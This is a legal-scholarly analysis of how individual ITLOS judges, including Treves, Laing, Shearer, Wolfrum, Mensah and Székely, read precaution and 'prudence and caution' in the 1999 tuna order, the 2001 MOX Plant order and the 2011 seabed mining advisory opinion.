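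Treves next discussed the Straddling Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, a UN treaty on fish that cross maritime boundaries. Under article 6, states may not use a lack of adequate scientific information as a reason for postponing conservation measures. Article 31 lets a court order provisional measures to prevent "damage to the stocks", without requiring the damage to be serious. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had signed the agreement but not ratified it, and it was not yet in force. Treves cited it as a sign of where international law was heading, and did not claim that it bound anyone in the case.

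### Laing's approach and principle

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, Edward Laing wrote more about precaution than any other judge. He first noted that the Tribunal had not named the precautionary principle in its reasons. He then reviewed its statements about prudence and caution, the scientific disagreement and the Tribunal's inability to assess the evidence conclusively, and called them "pregnant with meaning".

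He showed in a footnote how widely the scientists disagreed. Eminent scientists had given opposite opinions on the future number of breeding fish, the rate at which young fish joined the stock and the increase in deaths among juveniles. They also disagreed about whether anyone could prove that Japan's survey had not caused a fall in the stock, if one followed it.

Laing defined environmental precaution more broadly than Principle 15 does, because he included shifting the burden of proof to the state or other actor responsible for the risk. He listed critics' complaints that the idea was vague, that regulation was expensive, and that a remedy could create its own health risks.

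Laing wrote that it was "not possible, on the basis of the materials available and arguments presented", to determine whether customary international law recognised a precautionary principle. He explained in a footnote that treaties described precaution variously as a principle, an approach, a concept, a measure or an action. No authoritative judicial decision unequivocally supported it, scholars were indecisive, and domestic law was uncertain or still changing.

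This is a sensible position for a judge who has to rule within weeks. Lowe later defended the same kind of restraint on a different question, whether the Tribunal should have said more about the arbitral panel's jurisdiction. He wrote that lawyers in provisional measures proceedings have no time to argue such points thoroughly, so the Tribunal should avoid pronouncing on anything its decision does not require. Whether a contested rule is customary law seems at least as unsuitable for a quick answer as a point of jurisdiction.

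Laing was far more confident about the treaty. "It cannot be denied that UNCLOS adopts a precautionary approach", he wrote, citing the preamble, the articles on conserving fish in coastal waters and on the high seas, and the reference to serious harm in article 290. His reading is plausible, but this evidence does not put it beyond dispute. The articles require states to conserve fish, but that duty does not by itself establish what a state must do when scientists disagree about whether conservation is working. Article 119 comes closest, because it deals with the scientific basis of catch limits, but even there Laing relied on a commentary that found a precautionary "approach" in the article for cases where the data are missing or inadequate.

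He concluded from this that the Tribunal had "adopted the precautionary approach" for provisional measures in cases like this one. His conclusion leaves open whether states must take such an approach when no court is involved.

Laing chose the word "approach" deliberately. He mostly used "notion" neutrally and "principle" for the customary rule that the applicants alleged. He wrote that an approach brings "a certain degree of flexibility" and reflects reluctance to announce new norms too early, although he conceded that the label did not settle this.

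The distinction seems to have mattered to him. He mentioned the International Whaling Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling and a 1989 UN resolution on banning driftnet fishing as forerunners of the precautionary approach in fisheries. But he doubted whether they belonged with it, because they might point to a "more comprehensive normative framework" than the approach implied. If such bans go further than an approach does, then calling the tuna order an application of the precautionary approach claims less for it than the applicants would have liked.

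Laing also denied that the Tribunal had gone as far as his own definition. He wrote that it had "not, per se, engaged in an explicit reversal of the burden of proof". The words "per se" and "explicit" leave open the possibility of an implicit reversal, but he did not say one had occurred. He thought such matters best left to the arbitral panel where possible, and warned that reversing the burden could be unfair to fishermen unless scientists became more certain about the probable damage.

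Treves and Laing agreed that precaution explains the order, but they disagreed about whether the judges needed it. Treves thought the applicants had to show urgency and could do so only with the help of precaution. Laing thought the activity that causes the harm has to be imminent, but not necessarily the harm itself. He also denied that urgency was a formal requirement, beyond the need to act before the panel could, and treated it as one factor in deciding whether measures were "appropriate". He wanted the Tribunal to rely mainly on the rights of the parties rather than on harm to the environment. On his view, the judges had enough discretion to restrict the fishing without precaution, so his opinion is weaker evidence than Treves's that the order depended on it.

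Laing also gave an example of caution working in Japan's favour. The Tribunal had not ordered Japan to end the 1999 programme early, and he attributed this to the convenience of the parties, since Japan had argued that an interruption would make the data less valuable.

### Shearer's complaint about diplomacy

Neither Australia nor New Zealand had a national on the bench, so they jointly chose a judge for the case, Ivan Shearer of the University of Sydney. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer*, he went further than the Tribunal. He would have supported a finding that Japan was prima facie in breach of its obligations, and an order directed at Japan alone. In his view, the Tribunal had "behaved less as a court of law and more as an agency of diplomacy".

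He based his case for stronger measures on the "proved" fact that Japan had fished above its quota for two years without the consent of the other two countries, so his case did not depend on precaution. If unilateral fishing above the quota is itself a breach, a court can stop it without deciding who is right about the stock.

Shearer was more hesitant about precaution than one might expect of a judge chosen by the applicants. He doubted whether the principle could "of itself be a mandate for action" or give definitive answers to every question of environmental policy. He quoted the scholar Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who had pointed out that uncertainty is normal in fisheries science, so a straightforward application of the principle would make it impossible to fish at all. Shearer wrote that this was why some people preferred the word "approach", particularly for fisheries.

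He then noted that the Tribunal had "not found it necessary" to discuss the principle or the approach, and added that he believed the measures were "rightly based upon considerations deriving from a precautionary approach". Lowe left out "considerations deriving from" and changed "approach" to "principle", summarising Shearer as saying that the measures were rightly based on "the precautionary principle". A reader who had only Lowe's summary would think that a judge had found that the order applied the principle, when he had chosen the weaker word and explained why.

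Shearer also recorded that Japan had rejected the claim that the precautionary principle was part of general international law, while insisting that it was as committed as the applicants to sustainable fishing. This helps to explain the Tribunal's silence on the principle. Calling it law would have meant deciding a contested point against Japan, which the judges did not need to do in order to limit the catch.

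He traced the catch limits back to 1989, when the three countries set a total that remained in place because their joint commission could change it only by unanimous agreement. The applicants, Australia and New Zealand, regarded it as both the precautionary limit and the status quo, while Japan thought it was too low. Nobody can tell from the number whether the judges saw it as a precautionary limit or simply as the last total all three countries had agreed on.

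Shearer concluded that the Tribunal had no power to close the fishery or halve the total catch, because article 290 requires a request from a party. In his view, the judges may grant part of a request or modify it, but may not order a measure that no party wanted. If he is right, the parties' requests limit how precautionary an order can be, however alarming the evidence.

### The judges who would have waited

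*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas* shares the concern for the tuna but finds no urgency. Vukas wrote that stopping Japan's 1999 programme a few days early would save "only a hundred tonnes or so" of fish and have "only a symbolic value". The two sides had already named two of the arbitral panel's five members, and the panel would form before the end of the year, so it could deal with later seasons itself.

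Vukas was not convinced that the coming months were decisive for the survival of the stock. His main reason was that none of the fishing countries, including Australia and New Zealand, planned to reduce its regular catch in the rest of 1999, so he doubted that any of them was really worried. This inference is weak, because a country can worry about a shared stock and still see no point in cutting its own catch while everyone else keeps fishing, and that is a good reason to ask a court for limits. But he had a fair point against the requests as drafted, since the applicants proposed no cut in their own catches.

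Vukas and Treves hardly disagreed about the state of the fish: neither expected a collapse within months. They differed over whether a continuing decline was enough to establish urgency, and over who should lose when the evidence is doubtful. Vukas wrote that the applicants' evidence had "failed to convince" him, which implies that the burden of proof lies with the party asking for relief. Treves relied on caution where the evidence was doubtful. Their disagreement shows as clearly as anything in the tuna cases how a precautionary approach changes the assessment of urgency, because they started from nearly the same facts and reached opposite results.

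Vukas also considered the request that the parties act consistently with the precautionary principle. He grouped it with the requests not to aggravate the dispute or prejudice the outcome, and thought it "not urgent, and even not necessary" to remind the parties of such principles, so he did not dispute the principle's status. Most of his colleagues can hardly have left the principle out of the order for the same reason, since they granted the other two requests.

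Joseph Warioba (1999), in *Declaration by Judge Warioba*, objected to the catch limits because the Tribunal had admitted, in recital 80, that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. He argued that it therefore had "no basis" for setting a total catch by order and should leave the question to the arbitral panel. He said he did not disagree with the substance of the limits. He also saw no reason to discuss the marine environment, because no party had asked the Tribunal to do so and the case did not make it absolutely necessary.

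Warioba's argument about evidence directly conflicts with Principle 15 because he treated scientific uncertainty as a reason for the court to hold back. Eighteen judges voted for the limits anyway, so they must have thought that a court can restrict fishing without first resolving the science. This gives some support to the view that they acted on precaution, but they could also have answered Warioba that the Tribunal did not have to work out a safe catch to reuse a figure the parties had agreed on.

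### Six judges on the stock, and two narrower opinions

The largest group to write together was the six judges who signed the two-paragraph *Joint Declaration of Vice-President Wolfrum and Judges Caminos, Marotta Rangel, Yankov, Anderson* (1999). The sixth was Judge Eiriksson. They fully shared the Tribunal's views in recitals 71, 77 and 80. They wrote that the evidence indicated the stock was severely depleted, although uncertainties remained about its life cycle and scientists differed on its prospects. Cooperation in the joint commission had not been effective, and fishers outside it were catching more. The judges wrote that a reduction in everybody's catches in the short term "would assist the stock to recover" in the longer term.

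Six judges suggested reducing catches, whereas the Tribunal only held the three countries to their existing limits. New Zealand's ministers said in Scoop's *Landmark Decision* that these judges "went further" than the order, which is true of catches but not of precaution. The judges endorsed the recital containing "prudence and caution" by its number and did not call it precautionary. They argued that the stock was in bad shape and that smaller catches would help, an argument that does not depend on the precautionary principle. They cited the duty to cooperate under article 64 of UNCLOS as the legal basis.

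*Separate Opinion of Judges Yamamoto and Park* (1999) is about fairness to Japan and does not discuss the science. In 1998 Australia had refused to let Japanese boats visit its ports or fish for other species in its waters. The judges argued that if the Tribunal was going to suspend Japan's experimental fishing, it could have dealt with Australia's retaliation too. Soji Yamamoto, who was Japanese, had voted against both the catch limits and the restriction on experimental fishing, while Choon-Ho Park had voted for every measure.

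Eiriksson explained in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Eiriksson* why he voted against the two general measures. He did not want binding orders so broad that a party "cannot be entirely clear" whether a given action would break them. His example was again the closing of ports to fishing boats.

Eiriksson did not mention the requested measure on the precautionary principle, but his objection would apply fully to it. His dissent is thus the strongest written support for the suggestion that the Tribunal dropped the request because it was too vague. The votes weaken this explanation considerably, since twenty of the twenty-two judges were willing to prescribe the measures he found too vague.

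### Evidence from inside the bench

Oxman, who had served as a judge ad hoc at the Tribunal, wrote that the "only hard data" on a judge's contribution are the opinions he wrote for himself. Outsiders do not know precisely what the judge contributed to the deliberations, and those who were in the room "may know, but they cannot say". Oxman was writing about Treves, but the same is true of every member of the bench. These texts therefore matter a great deal, but they settle little.

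Three of the eighteen judges who voted for the catch limits wrote opinions connecting the order with a precautionary approach. Six others gave their reasons without mentioning precaution, one wrote about Australian ports, and eight wrote nothing. The three presented the connection as their own view. Treves wrote "in my opinion", Shearer wrote "I believe", and Laing offered to "clarify and critique" what he understood the Tribunal to have stated. No judge disputed their account, but this proves little, because judges do not normally use their opinions to correct each other's descriptions of a shared text. They also had only a week between the end of the hearing and the order.

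In their separate opinions, Treves and Laing both remarked on what the order left out. Treves's reference to "the reluctance of the Tribunal" is the closest thing to testimony that his colleagues deliberately avoided the question. But he was describing their reluctance to say whether precaution was binding custom, and they may still have been quite willing to act on it.

Treves's regret at the missing explanation is harder to interpret. He may have proposed a sentence about precaution and lost, or the judges may not have had time to agree on one, given what Shearer called "the extreme time pressure". Only a defeated proposal would suggest that at least some colleagues objected to the reasoning itself. Two years later, Rüdiger Wolfrum, the first signatory of the joint declaration, wrote separately in the MOX Plant case and read the tuna order more narrowly than Treves had.

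## What the judges wrote separately in the MOX Plant case of 2001

In December 2001 the Tribunal refused to stop the MOX fuel plant at Sellafield, but ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate over its risks. All twenty-one judges voted for the order, and thirteen of them explained their views in eight texts. Alberto Székely, the judge ad hoc whom Ireland had chosen, voted for the order but wrote that he disagreed with the refusal to stop the plant.

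The Tribunal barely explained its refusal to order the measures Ireland had requested. In recital 81 it said only that the situation was not urgent enough to require them in the short period before the arbitral panel formed. Four judges who agreed with the result (Wolfrum, Treves, Mensah and Anderson) thought the Tribunal should have said more, and each gave his own explanation. They differed over how far a court may go into disputed science at the interim stage.

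Two of the eight texts, *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Nelson* (Nelson, 2001) and *Separate Opinion of Judge Jesus* (Jesus, 2001), discuss only article 282 of UNCLOS, under which another binding procedure that the parties have accepted can take priority over the UNCLOS courts. Neither opinion covers risk or proof, although Jesus also signed a joint declaration that dealt with scientific uncertainty.

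### Wolfrum's case against precaution

*Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* gives the fullest argument against relying on precaution. Wolfrum began by writing that it was "still a matter of discussion" whether the precautionary principle or approach had become customary law. He added that the Tribunal had not mentioned either in the tuna order. He had been Vice-President of the 1999 bench, so his remark weighs against citing that order as authority for the principle. But he said only that the words were missing, which nobody disputes. He did not say that the judges had rejected the idea.

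Wolfrum also noted that the principle is part of the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic. Ireland and the United Kingdom were both parties, so Ireland might have been able to rely on the treaty as binding without proving that the principle was customary law. Wolfrum did not pursue the point. Earlier in his opinion, he had insisted that duties under OSPAR exist separately from duties under UNCLOS, even where they are identical.

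Wolfrum thought that if the principle applied, its only generally agreed consequence would be to reverse the burden of proof. A state that wants to start or continue an activity would have to prove that the activity "will not result in any harm". This account of what lawyers agreed on is doubtful, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not reverse the burden of proof, and hardly any industrial plant could meet a standard of no harm at all. But Wolfrum was responding to Ireland, which had argued for this version of the principle.

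Wolfrum also argued that Ireland would have lost even if the precautionary principle were customary law, because provisional measures "should not anticipate a judgment on the merits". The rule exists because interim relief is exceptional, so a court that has heard little evidence should leave the main question to the judges who will hear the whole case.

In the MOX case, the main question was hard to avoid. Under UNCLOS, a substance counts as pollution only if its introduction into the sea is likely to have harmful effects. To protect Ireland from pollution, the Tribunal would have needed what Wolfrum called a "summary assessment" of the radioactivity of the Irish Sea, the plant's potential impact and the effect on Ireland's rights. He thought that this assessment was the arbitral panel's job, and that invoking the precautionary principle did not remove the limit.

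The rule is sound, but Wolfrum applied it very broadly. Finding that pollution might be serious does not decide whether it will be, and the panel can modify or revoke the measures anyway. If the Tribunal may not make even a summary assessment, it can hardly ever act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment unless both sides agree about the danger, and a respondent can defeat a request by disputing the science. Wolfrum limited his conclusion to "the present circumstances", so he may not have intended this result. But the only other circumstances he described were those of the tuna cases, where the parties had agreed about the state of the stock.

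His last objection was that Ireland's approach would make provisional measures "automatic". If an applicant plausibly claimed that a plant was dangerous, reversing the burden of proof would require the respondent to disprove the claim. The respondent could never succeed if the court were also barred from evaluating the evidence because that would anticipate the merits. Every plausible claim would then lead to an order, although the court is supposed to consider the rights of both sides.

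This is a good argument against reversing the burden of proof in a court that cannot weigh evidence. It is much weaker against the Rio version, under which the applicant still has to establish a serious threat and the response has to be cost-effective. Wolfrum himself accepted that a court dealing with a future event does not need certainty, since "probability is sufficient", and to that extent he already allowed for this mild version of precaution.

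### Two accounts of the tuna order

Ireland wanted the Tribunal to do what it had done in the 1999 tuna cases. Wolfrum replied that the situation then was "quite different", because the parties had agreed that the tuna stock was at its historically lowest level. The Tribunal had "only" stated that the parties should act with prudence and caution to ensure effective conservation. In the MOX case, it would have had to treat the possible radioactivity as harmful without being able to assess the evidence.

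Seven of his colleagues described the tuna order differently in the *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus* (2001). They wrote that the parties in the MOX case showed "an almost total lack of agreement on the scientific evidence". Given this uncertainty, they thought the Tribunal "might have been expected" to follow the tuna cases and preserve the existing situation. They added, "In its wisdom, it did not do so."

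Wolfrum thought the tuna measures depended on what the parties had agreed, while these seven judges associated them with scientific uncertainty. Six of the seven had sat with him in the tuna cases and joined in making the 1999 order, and two of them, Caminos and Eiriksson, had also signed the joint declaration with him that year.

Each account fits part of the tuna order. The parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted, but not that Japan's experimental fishing would make things worse. Wolfrum's distinction therefore holds for whether a threat existed, but not for what caused it, which was disputed in both cases. The joint declaration supports the view that scientific uncertainty helped to justify the tuna measures. It does not show that the seven judges had the precautionary principle in mind, because they never mentioned it and interim relief ordinarily serves to preserve the existing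 situation.

The seven still voted to let the plant open, for three reasons. The United Kingdom had promised no associated sea transport in the relevant period. It had also stated that starting the plant and introducing plutonium was not irreversible. More important to the judges, the two governments had barely cooperated over the plant's environmental impact, and the judges thought that requiring them to do so was the most effective measure available. They hoped the consultations would produce "a common understanding of the scientific evidence".

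The second reason is the weakest, because ITLOS had also recorded Ireland's opposing argument and the seven judges did not say why they preferred the British statement.

### Wolfrum on cooperation

Wolfrum fully endorsed the recitals on cooperation, including the Tribunal's statement that "prudence and caution require" the two countries to exchange information. He called the duty to cooperate a *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, of the environmental part of UNCLOS and of customary law. He argued that it balances state sovereignty by requiring states to take community interests into account. He concluded that it was "a matter of prudence and caution" for the parties to cooperate as ordered.

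Wolfrum could not have taken "prudence and caution" to mean the precautionary principle as he understood it, because he used the phrase with approval after finding that the principle could not be applied. No other judge in either case separated the two so clearly. But Wolfrum had defined the principle by its reversed burden of proof, so his opinion is good evidence that the phrase did not include this strong version, but little evidence about the mild one.

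His position is coherent because a court can order two governments to talk without deciding whether a plant is dangerous or who has to prove it. It is harder to reconcile with his rule against anticipating the merits. Ireland had asked the arbitral panel to declare that the United Kingdom had breached its duty to cooperate, so the Tribunal was ordering something very close to what Ireland hoped to win at the end. The order can be defended on the ground that requiring cooperation from now on does not decide whether the United Kingdom had failed to cooperate before, but the same defence would cover an order to delay the plant, which would not have decided whether the plant polluted the sea.

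### Treves two years later

Treves agreed with the refusal but found it "regrettable" that the Tribunal had not explained it more fully. He offered his own explanation, which distinguished Ireland's substantive right not to suffer pollution or the risk of it from its procedural rights to receive information and cooperation. In his reading, the Tribunal found no urgency in protecting the substantive right but implicitly accepted that protecting the procedural rights was urgent.

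He observed that the judges had not mentioned "precautionary considerations" in connection with the substantive right. He explained that the evidence had not reached the stage where precaution becomes relevant. The parties' scientific arguments did not focus precisely enough on whether starting the plant could significantly increase radioactivity in the Irish Sea, or the risk of such an increase, during the few months before the panel could act. The evidence was not "substantial and focused enough" even to discuss whether it was conclusive.

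This adds a step that was missing from his 1999 opinion. On this view, a court first asks whether evidence links the activity to a risk within the relevant period. The court has to decide how to handle the remaining doubt only if such evidence exists, and precaution can help with that decision.

It is hard to tell whether Treves applied the same standard in both cases. In 1999 he had counted each small decline in the tuna stock as serious harm, because together the declines led towards a collapse. Ireland's Attorney General, Michael McDowell, made a similar argument about accumulation at the 2001 hearing. He said that the Irish Sea was already among the most radioactively polluted seas in the world and that the plant would add to the discharges (ITLOS, *Minutes of Public Sittings*, 2001). But Treves looked for a "significant increase" within a few months. He did not explain the difference.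 One possible explanation is that everyone accepted that the tuna were in serious trouble, whereas the condition of the Irish Sea was in dispute.

Asking for focused evidence can also be unfair when the other side holds the information. McDowell told the judges that Ireland did not know how much the plant would discharge, or which substances, because the United Kingdom would not share the details. He said that Ireland had commented on the plant's environmental statement in 1994 and received no response, and that the United Kingdom gave its first substantive response to any of Ireland's communications the day before Ireland began arbitration. McDowell was arguing Ireland's case, and the United Kingdom maintained that it had produced evidence that any risk was tiny. But if he was even partly right, requiring focused evidence could let a state defeat a request for relief by withholding its data.

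The cooperation measure partly solves this problem. Treves expected the exchange of information to bring the parties' disagreement "into sharper focus" before the panel met, so Ireland might have had better evidence by then.

Treves also wrote that prudence and caution were "nonetheless" mentioned in the recital on cooperation. The word suggests that he still took the phrase as a reference to precaution, which the Tribunal had left out when dealing with pollution. He was unsure whether precaution belonged in that recital, since "it may be discussed" whether it suits procedural rights. He linked precaution to those rights through due diligence, the duty to make appropriate efforts to prevent harm. A state that refuses to share information or consult its neighbours may be failing in that duty, whatever the eventual harm.

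### Where Wolfrum and Treves disagree

Much of Wolfrum's argument does not apply to Treves's 1999 position, because Treves had left open whether customary law required precaution and had not proposed reversing the burden of proof. The two judges also voted the same way on every measure in both cases.

Judges Treves and Wolfrum disagree over whether a tribunal may use precaution to judge urgency without weighing the evidence. In 1999, Treves relied on caution to find the situation urgent despite doubt about whether the tuna stock had recently improved. Wolfrum argued that a tribunal cannot evaluate contested evidence at the provisional measures stage, and that applying precaution without evaluating the evidence would favour any party with a plausible story.

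Treves's best reply is his own vote in 2001. He accepted a precautionary approach to urgency but still refused to stop the plant, because Ireland's evidence did not address the relevant months. A court that follows his approach can reject a plausible claim, so measures do not become automatic. It can also ask whether the evidence is specific without deciding which scientists are right. A court that declines to look at the evidence is not neutral, because the plant then starts and the applicant bears the risk.

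Wolfrum could reasonably reply that deciding whether evidence is "substantial and focused" already involves weighing it. Applicants with good lawyers would soon learn to commission an expert report on the right period, and the tribunal would then grant measures out of caution. He could also say that the measures in 1999 depended less on precaution, since nobody disputed that the stock had been declining for years. In the MOX case, precaution would have had to justify measures without any agreement about the danger.

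Treves seems to be right on the narrow point. Article 290 requires the court to consider whether measures are appropriate to prevent serious harm, and it cannot do that in a contested case without forming some view of the evidence. Wolfrum's objection remains a strong reason to require substantial evidence before the court relies on caution, particularly when the applicant wants to stop an activity altogether.

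### How much an applicant has to show

Thomas Mensah, who had presided over the tuna cases, set a fairly low standard of probability. *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah* (Mensah, 2001) requires a "credible possibility" of irreparable prejudice to a party's rights. He also used the phrase "reasonable possibility", including for serious harm to the marine environment.

This standard is lower than the one in the English text of recital 64, which requires harmful action to be "likely", and is much closer to the French text. Mensah did not mention precaution, and had little need to because the standard was so low.

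The time limit was much stricter, because the possibility of irreversible prejudice or serious harm had to exist before the arbitral panel formed, which he expected before the spring of 2002. The full effects of the harm could come later, provided the Tribunal could reasonably foresee them. But he found too little evidence that such prejudice or harm might occur in those few months solely because the plant had started. He thought the Tribunal should show "considerable self-discipline" and stay out of the dispute over long-term risks, on which "reasonable minds can and will probably differ".

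Mensah wrote that both parties appeared to agree that starting the plant was not "technically" irreversible. Ireland's complaint, however, was about what was possible in practice. He also thought that the United Kingdom ran the greater risk, because the panel might later order it to decommission the plant. Wolfrum made a similar point and added that it was for the United Kingdom to decide whether to take that risk. This reasoning addresses the money spent on the plant better than it addresses any radioactive material that had already reached the sea.

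He read the refusal as a finding that the evidence was not enough to justify using an exceptional power, not as a finding that harm would not occur. On this reading, Ireland could argue any point it had lost again before the panel.

Mensah's reasoning does not explain the measure he voted for. He found that breaches of Ireland's procedural rights were not irreparable either, because the panel could send the British "back to the drawing board". By his own test, the Tribunal would have had no ground for ordering cooperation unless another reason, such as prudence and caution, was enough. He regretted that the Tribunal had not dealt with this point, but he did not resolve it himself.

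Anderson, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, was more consistent and would have ordered nothing. He thought the Tribunal had gone too far in two respects. He doubted its reasoning on the arbitral panel's jurisdiction, and he would have encouraged contacts between the governments in its reasoning instead of prescribing them. His model was the International Court's 1991 order in the Great Belt case, in which the Court indicated no measures but welcomed negotiation. He thought existing arrangements, including those under the Euratom treaty on nuclear energy, already covered monitoring and pollution prevention.

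Anderson also thought the Tribunal had not gone far enough, because it made no finding on harm. He would have supported a finding that Ireland had not shown that irreparable prejudice or serious harm "would" occur before the panel formed. He pointed out that the expected discharges were very small and that the plant was more than 100 miles from Ireland. The European Commission had issued a positive opinion after a review by independent experts. He also quoted a recent study of the Irish Sea whose overall prognosis was "cautious optimism".

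Anderson examined the evidence, which Wolfrum thought the Tribunal could not do. Anderson and Mensah both left the burden of proof with Ireland, but Mensah required it to show only that harm "might" occur, while Anderson required proof that it "would". An applicant with suggestive but incomplete data might therefore satisfy Mensah but would probably not satisfy Anderson. Neither judge relied on precaution to make up for missing evidence.

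### Székely on urgency and doubt

Székely, in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*, accused his colleagues of contradicting themselves. They found that the situation was not urgent enough to stop a plant due to start on 20 December. Yet they ordered the two governments to consult "forthwith" and to report by 17 December, three days before the plant opened. If the opening date did not matter, he asked, why require a report just before it? He thought that the timetable gave the British a last chance to reconsider and amounted to a recognition of the danger Ireland alleged. (The United Kingdom met the deadline, according to Hansard (2001), the record of debates in the British Parliament.)

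Treves's division of rights resolves most of this, since consultation can be urgent even when preventing pollution is not. Consultation is also a small burden, so a court may reasonably require less justification for ordering it than for closing a plant. But the explanation is incomplete, because getting information before the plant starts is more useful to Ireland than getting it later only if starting the plant changes something, and the judges never said what.

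Székely also objected that the Tribunal had given the United Kingdom "the benefit of the doubt" without a basis in law or science. He blamed this partly on the judges' decision to consider the new plant separately from the rest of Sellafield and its record of accidents, and partly on their failure to act on an environmental statement he called "surprisingly empty and superficial". He wrote that, given such uncertainty, they should have applied the precautionary principle and therefore suspended the plant's start-up.

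He overstated the first point. The judges recorded the British claim that the risk was "infinitesimally small" but did not adopt it. The British case also had some support from the European Commission's opinion, which Anderson cited. But he was right about the practical effect, since the plant could start while the doubt remained.

*Precautionary approach*, an article on the Turkish legal site Lexpera, makes a related mistake. It attributes to the Tribunal, in recital 75, the conclusion that there was no ground for applying the principle, but in that recital the judges were reporting the United Kingdom's argument. Judge Wolfrum did reach such a conclusion in his separate opinion.

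After criticising the Tribunal for not applying the principle, Székely credited it with a weaker kind of precaution. He quoted Shearer's view that a precautionary approach lay behind the tuna measures, and said he thought the same of the cooperation measure. But he called that measure contradictory, because the Tribunal had refused to stop the plant and then ordered the two countries to devise ways to prevent pollution from it. He suggested that the Tribunal had contradicted itself in this way before.

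Székely was also unusually open about the deliberations. An important reason for his vote was that the Tribunal did not, "in the end", expressly base its refusal on not being satisfied that serious harm would occur. He added that if he had dissented, his colleagues would have adopted the cooperation measure on that basis, which he and possibly other judges could have found "totally unacceptable".

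If Székely's account is accurate, the judges left the question of harm out of recital 81 at least partly to keep the order unanimous. This would explain why four judges who favoured the refusal complained about the missing reasons. Székely described a disagreement about harm and did not say that anyone had bargained over "prudence and caution". But his account makes it more plausible that this phrase, too, was wording that judges with different views of precaution could agree on.

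## How later advisory opinions read the phrase

In 1999 only individual judges connected "prudence and caution" with a precautionary approach. In February 2011 eleven judges did so together, in a single paragraph (132) of an advisory opinion on seabed mining. When the Tribunal and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) later wrote about precaution and climate change, they quoted the surrounding paragraphs but not that one.

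### Nauru's questions about seabed mining

A private company can mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call "the Area", only if a state sponsors it. In 2008 a company sponsored by Nauru applied to the International Seabed Authority, which manages the Area, for permission to explore there. Nauru later worried about what it might owe if something went wrong. It argued that a state that allows mining on its own land usually risks only what it already has, but a small state that sponsors mining at sea could "face losing more than it actually has". It proposed that the Authority ask the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber for advice. The Authority's Council did not adopt Nauru's wording, and in May 2010 it sent the Chamber three questions that were more abstract. The first was what obligations sponsoring states have.

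No state accused another of wrongdoing in these proceedings. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities*, the official page on the case, lists twelve states that filed written statements in time and nine that spoke at the hearing. Australia filed a statement, but neither list includes New Zealand or Japan. Japan had the best reason to contest a precautionary reading of the tuna order, because it had denied in 1999 that the precautionary principle was part of general international law, but it was not there to do so. The judges had more than eight months, compared with the Tribunal's four weeks in 1999.

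Tullio Treves presided over the Chamber. He and four other members (Rüdiger Wolfrum, Marotta Rangel, Nelson and Chandrasekhara Rao) had sat in the tuna cases and voted for the catch limits. The opinion was unanimous, and no judge wrote separately. Treves had regretted in 1999 that the tuna order did not mention a precautionary approach, and Wolfrum had argued in 2001 that precaution could not help Ireland, but both joined the opinion's account of precaution.

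### A duty with two sources

The Chamber began with the Authority's regulations on exploring for nodules and sulphides, two kinds of mineral deposit. Both sets provide that sponsoring states "shall apply a precautionary approach" as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. In paragraph 127 of the 2011 opinion, the Chamber explained that the regulations turn this non-binding statement into a binding obligation. This part of the opinion is straightforward because the Chamber was reading a rule that the states running the Authority had already agreed to.

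In its 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber read the precautionary approach narrowly, stressing the limits in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, such as its reference to each state's capabilities. The Chamber added that the International Seabed Authority's regulations covered only prospecting and exploration, although it expected the Authority to repeat or develop the approach when it regulated mining.

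In paragraph 131 the Chamber went further, writing that precaution is also "an integral part" of the due diligence that sponsoring states owe in general, including outside the regulations. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by a company it sponsors, but does not have to guarantee that none occurs. According to the Chamber, the duty applies even where the scientific evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that disregarded those risks would fail to meet it.

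This threshold is lower than the one in Principle 15 because the potential damage need not be serious or irreversible. But a state has not disregarded a plausible risk if it investigates and concludes on decent grounds that the risk is small. The Chamber's wording also does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

The standard contract for exploring sulphides required the company to apply a precautionary approach, while the older contract for nodules did not mention one. The Chamber used the due diligence obligation to fill this gap, holding that a sponsoring state must still oblige its companies to adopt the approach. It also noted in passing that the French text of the sulphides contract has "principle" where the English has "approach", and attached no importance to the difference.

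### What paragraph 132 does with the tuna order

In paragraph 131, the Chamber tied precaution to due diligence without citing any authority. It offered its only precedent in paragraph 132, writing that the link "is implicit in the Tribunal's Order" of 1999. It found the link in recital 77, on prudence and caution. It found confirmation in recital 79, on the scientific uncertainty about conservation measures, and in recital 80, where the Tribunal had called for urgent measures although it could not conclusively assess the evidence.

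The Chamber's quotation from recital 77 stops after "conservation measures are taken", so it leaves out the order's words about preventing serious harm to the stock. It also omits the word "effective" before "conservation measures" without marking the omission, probably through a copying error. The first omission matters more because it removes the reference to how serious the harm had to be, directly after a paragraph in which the Chamber described a duty without any such threshold.

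The Chamber did not quote recital 71, in which the Tribunal had recorded that all three countries agreed the stock was at its lowest level in history. Wolfrum had relied on this agreement in 2001 to explain why the tuna cases could not help Ireland. Without recital 71, uncertainty alone seems to justify the tuna order. The seven judges who signed the joint declaration in the MOX Plant case had similarly associated the tuna measures with scientific uncertainty, but none of them sat in the Chamber.

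Recital 80 fits the Chamber's purpose rather badly. In it, the judges in the 1999 tuna cases explained why they, as a court, would act without having resolved the scientific questions, but the Chamber used it to confirm a duty that states owe in their own conduct. Treves had insisted on the distinction between the two in his separate opinion in the tuna cases, but the Chamber did not draw it in the paragraph written under his presidency.

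The Chamber was most likely interpreting the 1999 order with a concept that one of its members had developed since, rather than reporting what the Tribunal had meant. It called the link between due diligence and precaution "implicit" in the order, but supported this only with other parts of the order. It did not refer to the deliberations, which its members were not free to disclose, or to the separate opinions of Treves, Laing and Shearer, which would have helped. The judges of 1999 had not used the term "due diligence" in their reasons. Treves joined it to precaution later, in his own opinion in the MOX Plant case.

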